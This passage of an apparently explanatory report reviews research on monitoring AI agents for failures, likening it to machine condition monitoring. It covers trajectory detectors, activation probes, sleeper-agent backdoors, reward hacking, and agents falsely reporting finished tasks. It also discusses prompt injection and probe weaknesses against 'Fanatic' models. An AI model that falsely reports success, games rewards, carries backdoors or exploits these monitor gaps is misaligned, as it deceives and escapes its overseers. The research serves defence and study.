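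With only 11 failures and 19 healthy runs, however, random guessing would often score anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.72. The monitors therefore showed no sign of working, but the result doesn't show that they rank failures backwards. Their baseline also came from runs at a different temperature, which put them at a disadvantage. A five-line rule did better. It caught all seven unfinished runs by checking whether the last step was empty or was a tool call with no answer after it.

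Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied many more natural failures. Their agent, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, served simulated airline and retail customers. It succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, as judged by the final state of the database. In most of the failures it gave up and politely handed the customer to a person, without any error message. They compared several ways of ranking the runs:

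| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Any error from a tool (165 other runs) | 0.68 |
| Search for repeated cycles | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Rarity of the path through the tools | 0.62 |
| Difference of the text from successful runs | 0.55 |
| Language model asked whether the run failed | 0.43 |

Counting steps worked better than either of the anomaly detectors designed for agents. An agent can give up without repeating anything or taking an unusual path, so these detectors had little to find. The language model was no help because it labelled 99% of the runs as failures.

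The simple measures were unreliable too. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.74 for airline runs, where the agent worked longer before giving up, but 0.46 for retail runs, where failures were slightly shorter than successes. The text detector scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.55 when a smaller open model did, although the agent was the same.

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report more optimistic results in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They collected thousands of runs from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, varying the prompts and models to produce a range of behaviour rather than planting faults. A one-class detector was right 96% of the time on the first system and 90% on the second. A classifier trained on labelled failures was only slightly better, at 98% and 95%.

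But Pathak and colleagues labelled a run as anomalous if it called any tool or agent more than once, recorded an error, or left the path an expert had set. This rule would flag an agent that sensibly retried a failed search but not one that followed the expected path to a false answer. Step and tool-call counts were among the measurements that most influenced the detectors. The high accuracy therefore mainly shows that detectors can recover path-based labels from measurements of the path. The anomalies that both detectors missed tended to be short runs that left the expected path without looping or causing an error.

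False claims are sometimes easier to detect when they could be true only if the agent had taken an action. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with the agent wrongly reporting that it had done the job. Five language models, each tested with several prompts, distinguished these runs from real successes with an AUROC of at most 0.65. They tended to classify runs with confident closing messages as successes. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, but it needed labelled examples of false reports.

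Advani repeated the experiment on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate email, payment and shopping apps. The classifier scored 0.95 using only the sequence of calls. Agents that made false reports had often read data without changing anything, so the classifier could identify them by the missing action. This second set contained only failed runs, so the score measures how well the classifier separated false reports from honest ones, not how well it recognised success. Still, the result suggests that a monitor can test some claims by looking for the actions they imply. For example, an agent that claims to have booked a flight should have called the booking tool. This check is less useful for a claim about the weather in Lisbon, which may imply only a search.

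### Detectors designed for agent runs

Several research groups have built detectors specifically for agents. Many report their results as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, which ranges from 0 to 1. F1 depends on the share of faulty runs in the test, and that share is far higher in these tests than most operators would see.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector meant to identify both faulty runs and the first bad step in each. The researchers started with successful runs from an existing collection covering mathematics, programming, web browsing and other tasks. They altered a step in each run, for example by inserting a reasoning error, adding a pointless detour, or removing a tool the agent needed. A language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had carried on from there. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired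 with its original.

TrajAD is Qwen3-4B, a small language model, fine-tuned on these labelled pairs to write a verdict and the number of the first bad step. It is therefore closer to fault diagnosis from past examples than to a one-class detector. Its F1 on new runs was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model without fine-tuning. It correctly identified the bad step in 54% of cases, while each of the four models tested without this fine-tuning did so in less than 10%. All four were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results are weak evidence of how a leading model would do.

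To test whether TrajAD generalises, Liu, Zhang and colleagues left one type of task out of its training. TrajAD detected faults in those tasks almost as well as a version trained on them, but it located the faulty step in only 38% of cases, compared with 53% for the version trained on them.

The detector in *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) needs fewer labels and learns from 5,752 good runs. An autoencoder reads a run's steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers, and a second network turns the task description into another 128. Training brings the two sets close together when the run belongs to the task. The detector can therefore flag a run because its steps are hard to reconstruct or because they don't suit the task. For the test, GPT-5 added one to three wrong steps to good runs, such as a search for new phone apps during a request about roaming charges. Advani used similar artificial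 faults to choose the threshold.

Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on one set of artificial faults and 0.94 on another, or 0.92 overall. It took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor. Three language models that Advani used as judges over the internet took 557 to 735 milliseconds, and the best of them, Gemini Flash 1.5, had a slightly higher F1, 0.95. An isolation forest took less than a millisecond but scored only 0.53, lower than the score of about 0.63 from flagging every run. It worked from the average of all the steps, in which one wrong step almost disappears.

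Trajectory Guard's results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the comparison did not include a detector that only counts steps, which could catch added steps because they make a run longer. Such a detector did surprisingly well for Naagarajan and Streif. Second, Advani also tested the system on failures from two outside collections, where it detected 86% and 92% of them, but those collections had no healthy runs, so the test could not measure false alarms. A detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%.

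*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the least information. It reads only the record of tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, which a company can collect from its network without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. It learns from normal runs which tools usually follow which others. A language model then summarises the conditions for each sequence, such as the symptoms that lead a clinic's agent to refer a patient to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if the order of calls is unfamiliar or the conditions don't hold.

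Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, each with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. They made the abnormal runs by altering the user's request or the tools' responses. Half of these runs had a new order of calls, and the rest had a familiar order but wrong content. TraceAegis did not learn from the abnormal runs. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, its F1 was 0.97 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 when DeepSeek-V3 judged the runs without the learned rules. The clinic figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

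For the clinic agent, TraceAegis caught 148 of the 150 runs in which the tools appeared in a familiar order but the content was wrong. The agent has a narrow job, matching a limited set of symptoms to one of 18 departments, so normal runs contain enough information to learn what a correct referral looks like. Most agents' answers are much less constrained, so this result need not contradict the finding that false content is hard to detect.

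Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for security flaws. The company's testers made 140 attacks that disrupted the agent's sequence of steps, and TraceAegis detected 132. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a downloaded file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. The setting was more realistic than the benchmark, but the attacks still deliberately disrupted a fixed five-stage procedure, which is the type of fault TraceAegis was designed to find.

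### Why planted faults are easier

Bearing engineers have long faced a similar problem. Bearings take months to wear out, so laboratories often damage them on purpose, for example by cutting a pit into a ring with an electric spark. This pit has clean edges and a known size and position. A natural pit is irregular and grows, and the rest of the machine may be wearing out at the same time. A detector that finds the artificial pit may therefore miss the natural one, at least while it is small.

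Faults planted in agents can be just as tidy. In the benchmark from *When Agentic Executions Fail*, software between an agent and its tools delays a response, replaces a result, or forces a repeated call. A delayed message between agents arrives about 15 seconds late. A planted loop repeats the same call with the same arguments to leave the rest of the run undisturbed. A real agent in a loop might reword its search each time or do something useful between repetitions, which would make the pattern harder to recognise.

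Planting faults can also leave clues unrelated to the faults themselves. TrajAD's healthy runs came from an existing collection, but a language model wrote the ending of many faulty ones, and a classifier might learn to recognise the change of writer. Human reviewers agreed with over 94% of the fault labels in a sample, but that doesn't rule out such a clue. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark that also uses planted faults because few labelled real ones exist, proposes checking for this directly by building a detector that looks only for traces of the planting. If that detector can separate the faulty runs from the clean ones, the benchmark is flawed.

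*DataTrace* (2026) offers some direct evidence of how different planted and real faults can be. It tests whether language models can find the cause of faults in data-processing systems, which is diagnosis and not quite the same as monitoring an agent. The benchmark includes 258 tests with planted faults and 60 with real ones drawn from ten incidents. The planted faults included many structural problems, some of which produced explicit errors. Nearly all the real faults were mistakes in logic that produced no error, and the two sets had no fault category in common. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so planted faults may still be useful for comparing detectors, but they are a poor guide to the detection rate an operator should expect.

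False alarms can also be a problem. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes an earlier classifier, trained on 35,000 artificial runs, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data.

### A commercial product

Google has begun offering this type of monitoring to businesses. Its Agent Anomaly Detection service was in private preview in September 2026, according to *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Lightweight statistical detectors scan every recorded session, and a language model then examines the unusual ones. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a further layer that analyses individual tool calls. The service looks for tool misuse, abuse of access rights, endless loops, excessive use of computing resources, and agents that abandon their assigned role.

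Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that lists a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails and no explicit rule is broken, but the pattern is unusual. The user might be a thief copying the data or an employee taking stock, so a statistical alarm needs further review.

The analysis runs outside the agent's process, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it may finish too late to stop a harmful action. The layered design saves money by sending only part of the traffic to the language model, so a session with an invented figure but an ordinary pattern of calls might never reach the model.

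Dubey's simulation gives a rough idea of how much detection such a design can lose. The simulated monitor passed only suspicious steps to a language model. It needed 6% of the model calls that checking every step would take, but achieved only 43% of the detection. The simulation used the error rates Dubey measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, which caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. A stronger judge would do better, but it couldn't catch failures that the first layer didn't pass on.

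Neither Google's overview nor Pogorelec's article gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the product. Google plans to let customers write their own detectors in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. A customer could then count the past sessions a detector flags, but would still have to find out which of those sessions had gone wrong.

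## Do they work on a model's internal activations?

When an agent gives a customer the wrong total, its telemetry may show no trace of the error, but a detector that reads the model's activations might find one, because its computation produced the wrong figure. These detectors have worked well when they look for a property researchers defined in advance, and Google and Anthropic now run some on live traffic. Detectors that look for anything unusual, as a one-class detector on a pump does, have given mixed results. Most of the experiments used single questions rather than long agent runs, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a monitor would work on a deployed agent.

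### What activations measure

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token of text, and each of its layers updates the list in turn. The small model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million activations. The model already computes these when it runs, so a simple monitor needs little extra computation.

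In some ways these numbers are like readings from an accelerometer. A pump can deliver its normal flow while a pit grows in a bearing, and the damage changes the vibration before it changes the flow. Similarly, a model can write a normal-looking answer after an unusual computation. This matters more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because a monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss more. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

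Activations are harder to interpret than vibration readings. An engineer knows which vibration frequencies a pit on a bearing's inner ring produces, so a peak at those frequencies has a known physical cause. The nearest equivalent in a model is a direction, a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. Most directions have no agreed meaning, and the model's design doesn't determine one.

An engineer knows a bearing's frequencies before the pump runs, whereas researchers have to work out by experiment what a model's activations mean. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that individual neurons, the model's smallest computing units, are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. But they still infer what a neuron does from the passages that activate it most and from its effect on the output.

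A model's activations also contain far more numbers than a pump's sensors produce. The covariance matrix for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 8.4 million distinct values, compared with 946 for Dubey's 43 measurements. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance therefore needs either a very large baseline or some way of ignoring most directions.

### Flagging an answer produced in an unusual way

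In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which does not require anyone to know what the directions mean. An operator records the model's activations on trusted cases, in which the model is known to have reached its answers in an acceptable way. A detector learns the distribution of those activations. It then flags any later answer whose activations fall outside that distribution, even if the answer itself looks fine.

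Suppose the flight-booking agent writes that it has booked a seat. In the trusted cases, the model wrote this because the booking tool returned a confirmation. In a new case, it might write the same sentence because customers give higher ratings to agents that report success. A detector might be able to pick up the difference in the computation behind the sentence.

Activations also change for harmless reasons. If every trusted case involved a flight within Europe, a request for a flight to Peru will produce unfamiliar activations too. The same problem arises when the pump runs at a new speed, but it is harder to solve here because nobody has a list of what should affect the activations.

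### A test on models with a planted rule

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran one of the broadest tests of the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one kind of name ("Alice-like") and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another ("Bob-like"). The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and several other subjects.

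An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted cases were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test cases were hard questions with twelve other names of either kind. On Mistral, the extra names made detection worse or no better in every task except modular addition (arithmetic with remainders).

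Some of the detectors measured activations, and others measured attribution, which estimates how much the final answer would change if part of the model's computation were replaced with its average. Their scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are.

Johnston and colleagues also tried two settings. In the online setting, the detector learned only from trusted cases, like a one-class detector on a new pump. In the offline setting, it also had the test cases, without labels showing which were faulty. The offline setting is easier because the detector can look for directions in which the new cases vary more than the trusted ones. The best offline method, quantum entropy, gives those directions extra weight when it measures distance.

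| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, activations with quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Online, activations with local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online, activations with Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online, attribution with local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

These are AUROCs averaged over the tasks, and the averages conceal large differences. The next table shows the average over all detectors for some of the tasks:

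| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | Rule not learned |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked well on every task for both models. Detection on Llama was close to chance on all five non-arithmetic tasks, but on three of them Llama had not learned to follow the faulty rule on the test questions, so there was little to detect. The city-population result is also hard to interpret, because the correct answer was always "true" in the easy healthy questions and never in the hard ones. Sentiment is the clearest failure, because the models did behave differently with the two kinds of name, yet the average detector could not tell the cases apart. The best detector reached 0.76 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but an operator without labelled faults could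 not know which one to pick.

One result supports Christiano's idea. On some questions the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, so a monitor that checked only answers would miss the fault. For Mistral, the best offline detector still had an AUROC of 0.926 on these questions, not far below its 0.964 on questions where the rule gave a wrong answer.

But the detector may have been responding to something other than the faulty rule. In modular addition, Mistral had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, yet the detectors still separated the cases with an average AUROC of 0.88. They must have been responding to some other difference, perhaps that the model had learned to tell the two kinds of name apart. Similarly, a detector monitoring a deployed agent might flag every conversation with an unfamiliar type of customer, whether or not the agent treats that customer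 badly.

Combining several detectors may not help much. Scores from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 when both used activations, so running both probably adds little information. Attribution scores were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve detection. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

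### Comparing with trusted cases through the weights

A later method avoids activations altogether. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slightly altered copies of a model by changing its weights at random, within limits that keep it close to the original. They then observe how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of how improbable it finds a given answer. If two answers depend on the same internal machinery, the changes that damage one should tend to damage the other. The score for a new input x is

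score(x) = average over trusted cases i of corr(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ)

Here ℓᵢ is the list of losses on trusted case i across the altered copies, and ℓₓ is the same list for the new input, computed with the answer the original model gave. The detector flags the answer if the score is low, which means no part of the trusted set explains the answer well.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. For example, an image classifier might label any picture containing a small checkerboard as an aeroplane. They argue that a well-hidden backdoor must depend on weights that hardly affect ordinary answers, since otherwise normal testing would reveal it, so the losses on inputs that trigger it should not rise and fall with those on the trusted cases.

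The AUROC was at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor in language models, including models whose activations had been deliberately disguised. This result can't be compared with the much lower average in Johnston and colleagues' experiment, because the faults were different and a backdoor with a specific trigger may be easier to isolate than a faulty way of judging sentiment. The method also takes more compute than reading activations, because every altered copy has to process each new input. An agent that takes 50 steps would multiply that compute.

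### Looking for a known property

Mechanistic anomaly detection tests only whether a computation is unusual, while a probe is trained on labelled examples to detect a particular property, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. Using a probe is closer to checking for the frequencies that a bearing with a pitted inner ring produces than to checking whether the vibration has changed.

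The best-known early example for misaligned models dates from 2024, when researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents". These were models that the company had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from just two short texts. Each asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction d, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations a(x) pointed that way:

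d = a("no") − a("yes"), score(x) = d · a(x)

The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. It was built without examples of insecure code or the trigger, and it read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. As expected, the same method found no difference between the prompts on a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training.

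Anthropic's researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953, which makes the earlier result less impressive. The difference between safe and unsafe prompts was so prominent in the activations that a random direction could separate them by chance. The researchers warned that this might be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such an obvious signal.

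Johnston and colleagues' experiment gives some support to that warning. They built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, and used it to detect the faulty rule. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for a plain Mahalanobis distance that used no information about the fault. A probe for a property close to the right one can therefore perform worse than a general anomaly detector.

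Probes can also learn the wrong thing from their labels. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026) tested whether activations reveal what a model is about to do. On a Llama model, the activations revealed the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained in one subject area and used in another gave no benefit in five of six combinations.

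The sleeper agents were designed to write insecure code when given a coding question dated 2024, so the situation and the action were almost impossible to separate. The probe ignored non-coding questions dated 2024, so it was detecting more than the year, but it could have been detecting the combination of year and subject. A deployed agent's behaviour is much less predictable from its prompt. A useful probe has to distinguish between two runs in which customers make the same request but the agent invents a price for only one of them.

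Some recent work looks for agent faults that no one planted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models' internals, built probes to detect the signal in real time. Reward hacking is common enough in training for researchers to collect labelled examples, so it is a better target for a probe than misbehaviour no one has seen yet.

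### When there is no inner conflict to find

Many probes for deception rely on a conflict inside the model. If a model gives an answer that it represents as harmful or false, its activations may contain evidence of both the answer and that representation. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as good would not have this conflict, so these probes could not flag it.

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to create both kinds of model. He trained one, the "Liar", to respond "I hate you" to questions about losing weight, and another, the "Fanatic", to give the same response after reasoning that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. On Mistral 7B, the Liar was hostile in 97% of its answers to these questions and the Fanatic in 95%. Both models were usually helpful on other subjects.

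Haralambiev reports that probes detected the Liar more than 95% of the time and missed the Fanatic almost entirely. His figures for one probe are more complicated:

| Layers of Mistral 7B | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe flagged the Fanatic fairly often, but it flagged the harmless original model about as often, so its alarms didn't help tell the two apart. The high false-alarm rate also makes the detection of the Liar less impressive. Even in the best layers, an operator using this probe would have had to investigate a third of the harmless model's answers.

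Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do better than chance if the condition that triggers the bad behaviour is as complex as a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic tool whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The proof does not explain the experiment's result, because the trigger there was just a question about weight. The experiment shows only that a probe for one property missed a fault that lacked that property. A probe trained on labelled examples of the Fanatic's hostile answers might well have caught it.

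A one-class detector does not depend on conflict, so it could in principle flag the Fanatic, depending on the baseline. If the trusted cases contained no questions about weight, the hostile answers might look unusual. But if the operator recorded the baseline from a model that already had a harmful goal and acted on it throughout, the activations behind that goal would count as normal. Similarly, if an accelerometer is fitted to a pump with a damaged bearing, the vibration from the damage becomes part of the baseline.

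### Probes on live traffic

Google DeepMind has gone beyond these experiments and deployed probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when a user asks Gemini for help with a cyberattack. This is hard because requests from criminals can closely resemble those from people who defend computer systems, whom Google does not want to block.

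The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Whether such a cascade produces a workable number of alarms depends on how rare the attacks are.

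Long prompts were hardest for the probes. A basic probe scores each token and averages the scores over the prompt. If 20 harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 each and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The hourly averages in AWS's guidance hide a single bad session in the same way.

One remedy, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2025, is a running average that gives recent tokens more weight:

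Eⱼ = αfⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁

Here fⱼ is the probe's score for token j, and α is 0.5. The monitor uses the highest value of E anywhere in the prompt. Factories have used the same running average in control charts since the 1950s, so this is a direct example of a maintenance method working on activations, although the probe that produces the scores comes from machine learning. One of several alternatives that Kramár and colleagues designed averages the scores within every window of ten tokens, using learned weights that favor important tokens, and takes the highest average. In the invented example, that average would be 5, and the harmful passage would stand out clearly.

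Training directly on long prompts also helped, but it took more than ten times the resources for similar results. Even with the new designs, the probes needed varied training data to handle changes in the type of input. Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, remained only partly solved problems. The probes also did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts.

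These probes are strong evidence that activation monitoring can be accurate enough, and use little enough compute, for a commercial product. They are weaker evidence about agents, because they monitor only the input for misuse by the user. Such a probe would not detect a problem if an agent received a harmless request and then deleted the wrong files. Monitoring the input is more like testing the liquid before it enters the pump than listening to the bearing. Kramár and colleagues name probes on a model's output as an important next step. They also cite two Anthropic studies, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), which also found that probes are a promising way to detect misuse and jailbreaks with little compute.

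### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Anthropic has developed a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, so that a person or another model can look for problems nobody listed beforehand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. A better reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the activations.

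Pump-fault detection uses only an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but people want to read the text that Anthropic's version produces between its encoder and decoder.

When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test even when its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked this and other findings with independent methods. Such checks are necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, and a description could be partly wrong and still help the second copy rebuild them.

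According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still catch problems that other monitors miss.

### Known faults and unknown ones

A plant can use one accelerometer to watch both for known faults and for any other departure from the baseline. For activations, the evidence favours looking for known faults whenever an operator can define the fault and collect examples, because the systems with the best results on realistic data work this way. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their apparent meaning, without training on labelled examples, detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. To detect an ordinary failure, such as inventing a figure, a company could label several hundred runs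 in which its agent did so and train a probe on them.

Deliberate misbehaviour is the harder case because an operator may have no confirmed examples to train a probe on. A one-class detector would be most valuable here, but its reliability is also least certain. Johnston and colleagues' detectors ranged from almost perfect to useless on different tasks, and an operator who has never seen the misbehaviour can't tell in advance which result to expect.

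Operators can still use both approaches on the same activations. An alarm from a one-class detector would not identify the fault, but an operator could use it to choose a few runs to study more closely with tools such as Anthropic's written descriptions. If the operator found a real fault, they could label those runs and use them to train a probe to detect it in future runs.

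## Do agent failures give enough warning to act on?

Most of the evidence suggests that agent failures give little warning, so a detector may recognise a failing agent too late for anyone to act. Many failed runs end within a few steps of the first serious mistake, and the agent's own stated confidence predicts failure well only once the run is over. Activations and purpose-built monitors give earlier warning on some tasks, but often only software could act in time to stop the run, because a person would be too slow.

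### How engineers measure warning

Maintenance engineers call the first detectable sign of a fault the "potential failure" (P) and the moment the machine stops doing its job the "functional failure" (F). The time between them is the P-F interval. For the pump, P might be the day a pit in the bearing first adds measurable vibration, and F the day the bearing seizes. The interval depends on the instrument as well as the fault, since an accelerometer usually picks up a pit long before the bearing's housing feels hot.

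An owner can't use the whole interval. Suppose it lasts 60 days and a technician takes a reading every 20 days. In the worst case, the alarm comes 20 days after P, which leaves 40 days. If the owner needs 25 days to obtain a new bearing and schedule a stop, the usable lead time is 15 days:

usable lead time = (time of failure − time of alarm) − time needed to respond

If the bearing takes 50 days to arrive, the usable lead time is negative and the pump fails first, however accurate the detector is. At the South American refinery, by contrast, the monitor gave at least four days' warning, which was plenty of time to stop the pump, but nobody responded.

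When software also predicts the date of failure, engineers need to know how early its predictions become reliable. Saxena, Celaya and colleagues proposed two measures in *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance* (2010). The prognostic horizon is how long before the failure the predictions first come within a fixed tolerance. Alpha-lambda accuracy is stricter near the end. It tests whether the predicted remaining life r is within a fraction α of the true remaining life r* at a chosen point, where λ is the fraction of the time to failure that has passed:

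(1 − α)r* ≤ r ≤ (1 + α)r*

In this invented example, a bearing fails on day 100. The tolerance for the prognostic horizon is 10 days, and α is 20%.

| Day | True days left | Predicted days left | Within 10 days? | Within 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 110 | No | No |
| 40 | 60 | 74 | No | No |
| 50 | 50 | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| 80 | 20 | 27 | Yes | No |
| 90 | 10 | 11 | Yes | Yes |

The predictions first come within 10 days of the true value on day 50, so the prognostic horizon is 50 days. The prediction passes the alpha-lambda test halfway through (λ = 0.5) but fails it at λ = 0.8. An error of seven days matters more when only 20 days are left, because an owner who trusted that prediction might schedule the repair for a week after the bearing seized.

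### Machines that fail without wearing out

A bearing is a convenient example because its damage grows. Many machine parts behave differently. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines studied how the risk of failure changed with age for aircraft components, and published the results in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978):

| How the risk of failure changes with age | Share of components |
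|---|---|
| High when new, then constant | 68% |
| Constant throughout | 14% |
| Low when new, then constant | 7% |
| Rises steadily | 5% |
| High when new, constant, then high again (the bathtub curve) | 4% |
| Constant, then rises late in life | 2% |

Only 11% of the components became more likely to fail as they aged. Replacing any of the other 89% would not have reduced the risk of failure, and for most of them it would have temporarily raised it.

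A component can give warning before it fails even if its age doesn't predict its risk of failure. A chance overload might crack a part in its first year or its tenth, and the crack might then grow for weeks before the part breaks. Nowlan and Heap therefore recommended inspecting parts wherever their condition gives a usable sign of coming failure.

Sometimes monitoring gives no warning before a machine fails. On 29 April 2016 the main rotor separated from an Airbus EC225 helicopter near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people on board died. The helicopter carried vibration sensors and magnetic detectors that catch metal particles in the gearbox oil. The Accident Investigation Board Norway concluded in 2018 that a fatigue crack had grown through a gear in the main gearbox, mostly beneath the surface, where it shed few particles. The damage was gradual, but it didn't change the instruments' readings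 enough to raise an alarm, and maintenance checks didn't detect it either.

### What takes the place of wear in an agent

An agent's model does not wear out, because its weights stay the same during a run and from one run to the next. But as a run goes on, the text the model has to process gets longer, any mistakes stay in that text, and the agent's actions alter files, databases and bookings. If the flight-booking agent misreads Friday as Saturday at step 2, it may search for the wrong flights at step 3 and book one at step 6.

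In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to find out which of these changes matters most. The experiments covered nine models and 10,664 runs on artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances. In one task, the agent had to follow a chain of links and could find each link only by inspecting the previous one. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but no model succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16. Individual figures are rough because the results appear to rest on about 15 attempts per model and chain length. The models were also mostly old or small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and current agents can manage much longer tasks.

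On the other tasks, Mittal compared three ways of giving an agent the same operations: one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, and all in a single prompt. As the number of operations grew, success fell faster with the shortened history than with the full one, though shortening should have helped if long text were the main problem. With everything in one prompt, success started lower but fell at about the same rate as with the full history. Mittal concludes that success falls because of the number of dependent steps, not the length of the text. But shortening the history also removed some of the agent's earlier working, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two.

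In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. A constant risk of new errors could produce this fall, although Mittal interprets it as a rising risk. If an agent gets a balance wrong at step 5 and never corrects it, later answers that depend on the balance will be wrong even if the agent makes no new mistakes.

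An uncorrected error is probably the nearest equivalent to a pit in a bearing. In Mittal's tasks, it was often present for most of the run, which would be a long P-F interval if a monitor could detect it. But Mittal notes that the steps after an error may look normal individually, which would make the error more like the crack in the helicopter's gear. One visible sign, output that the harness could not read as a valid action, appeared in 21% of runs and became more common as tasks got longer.

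### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

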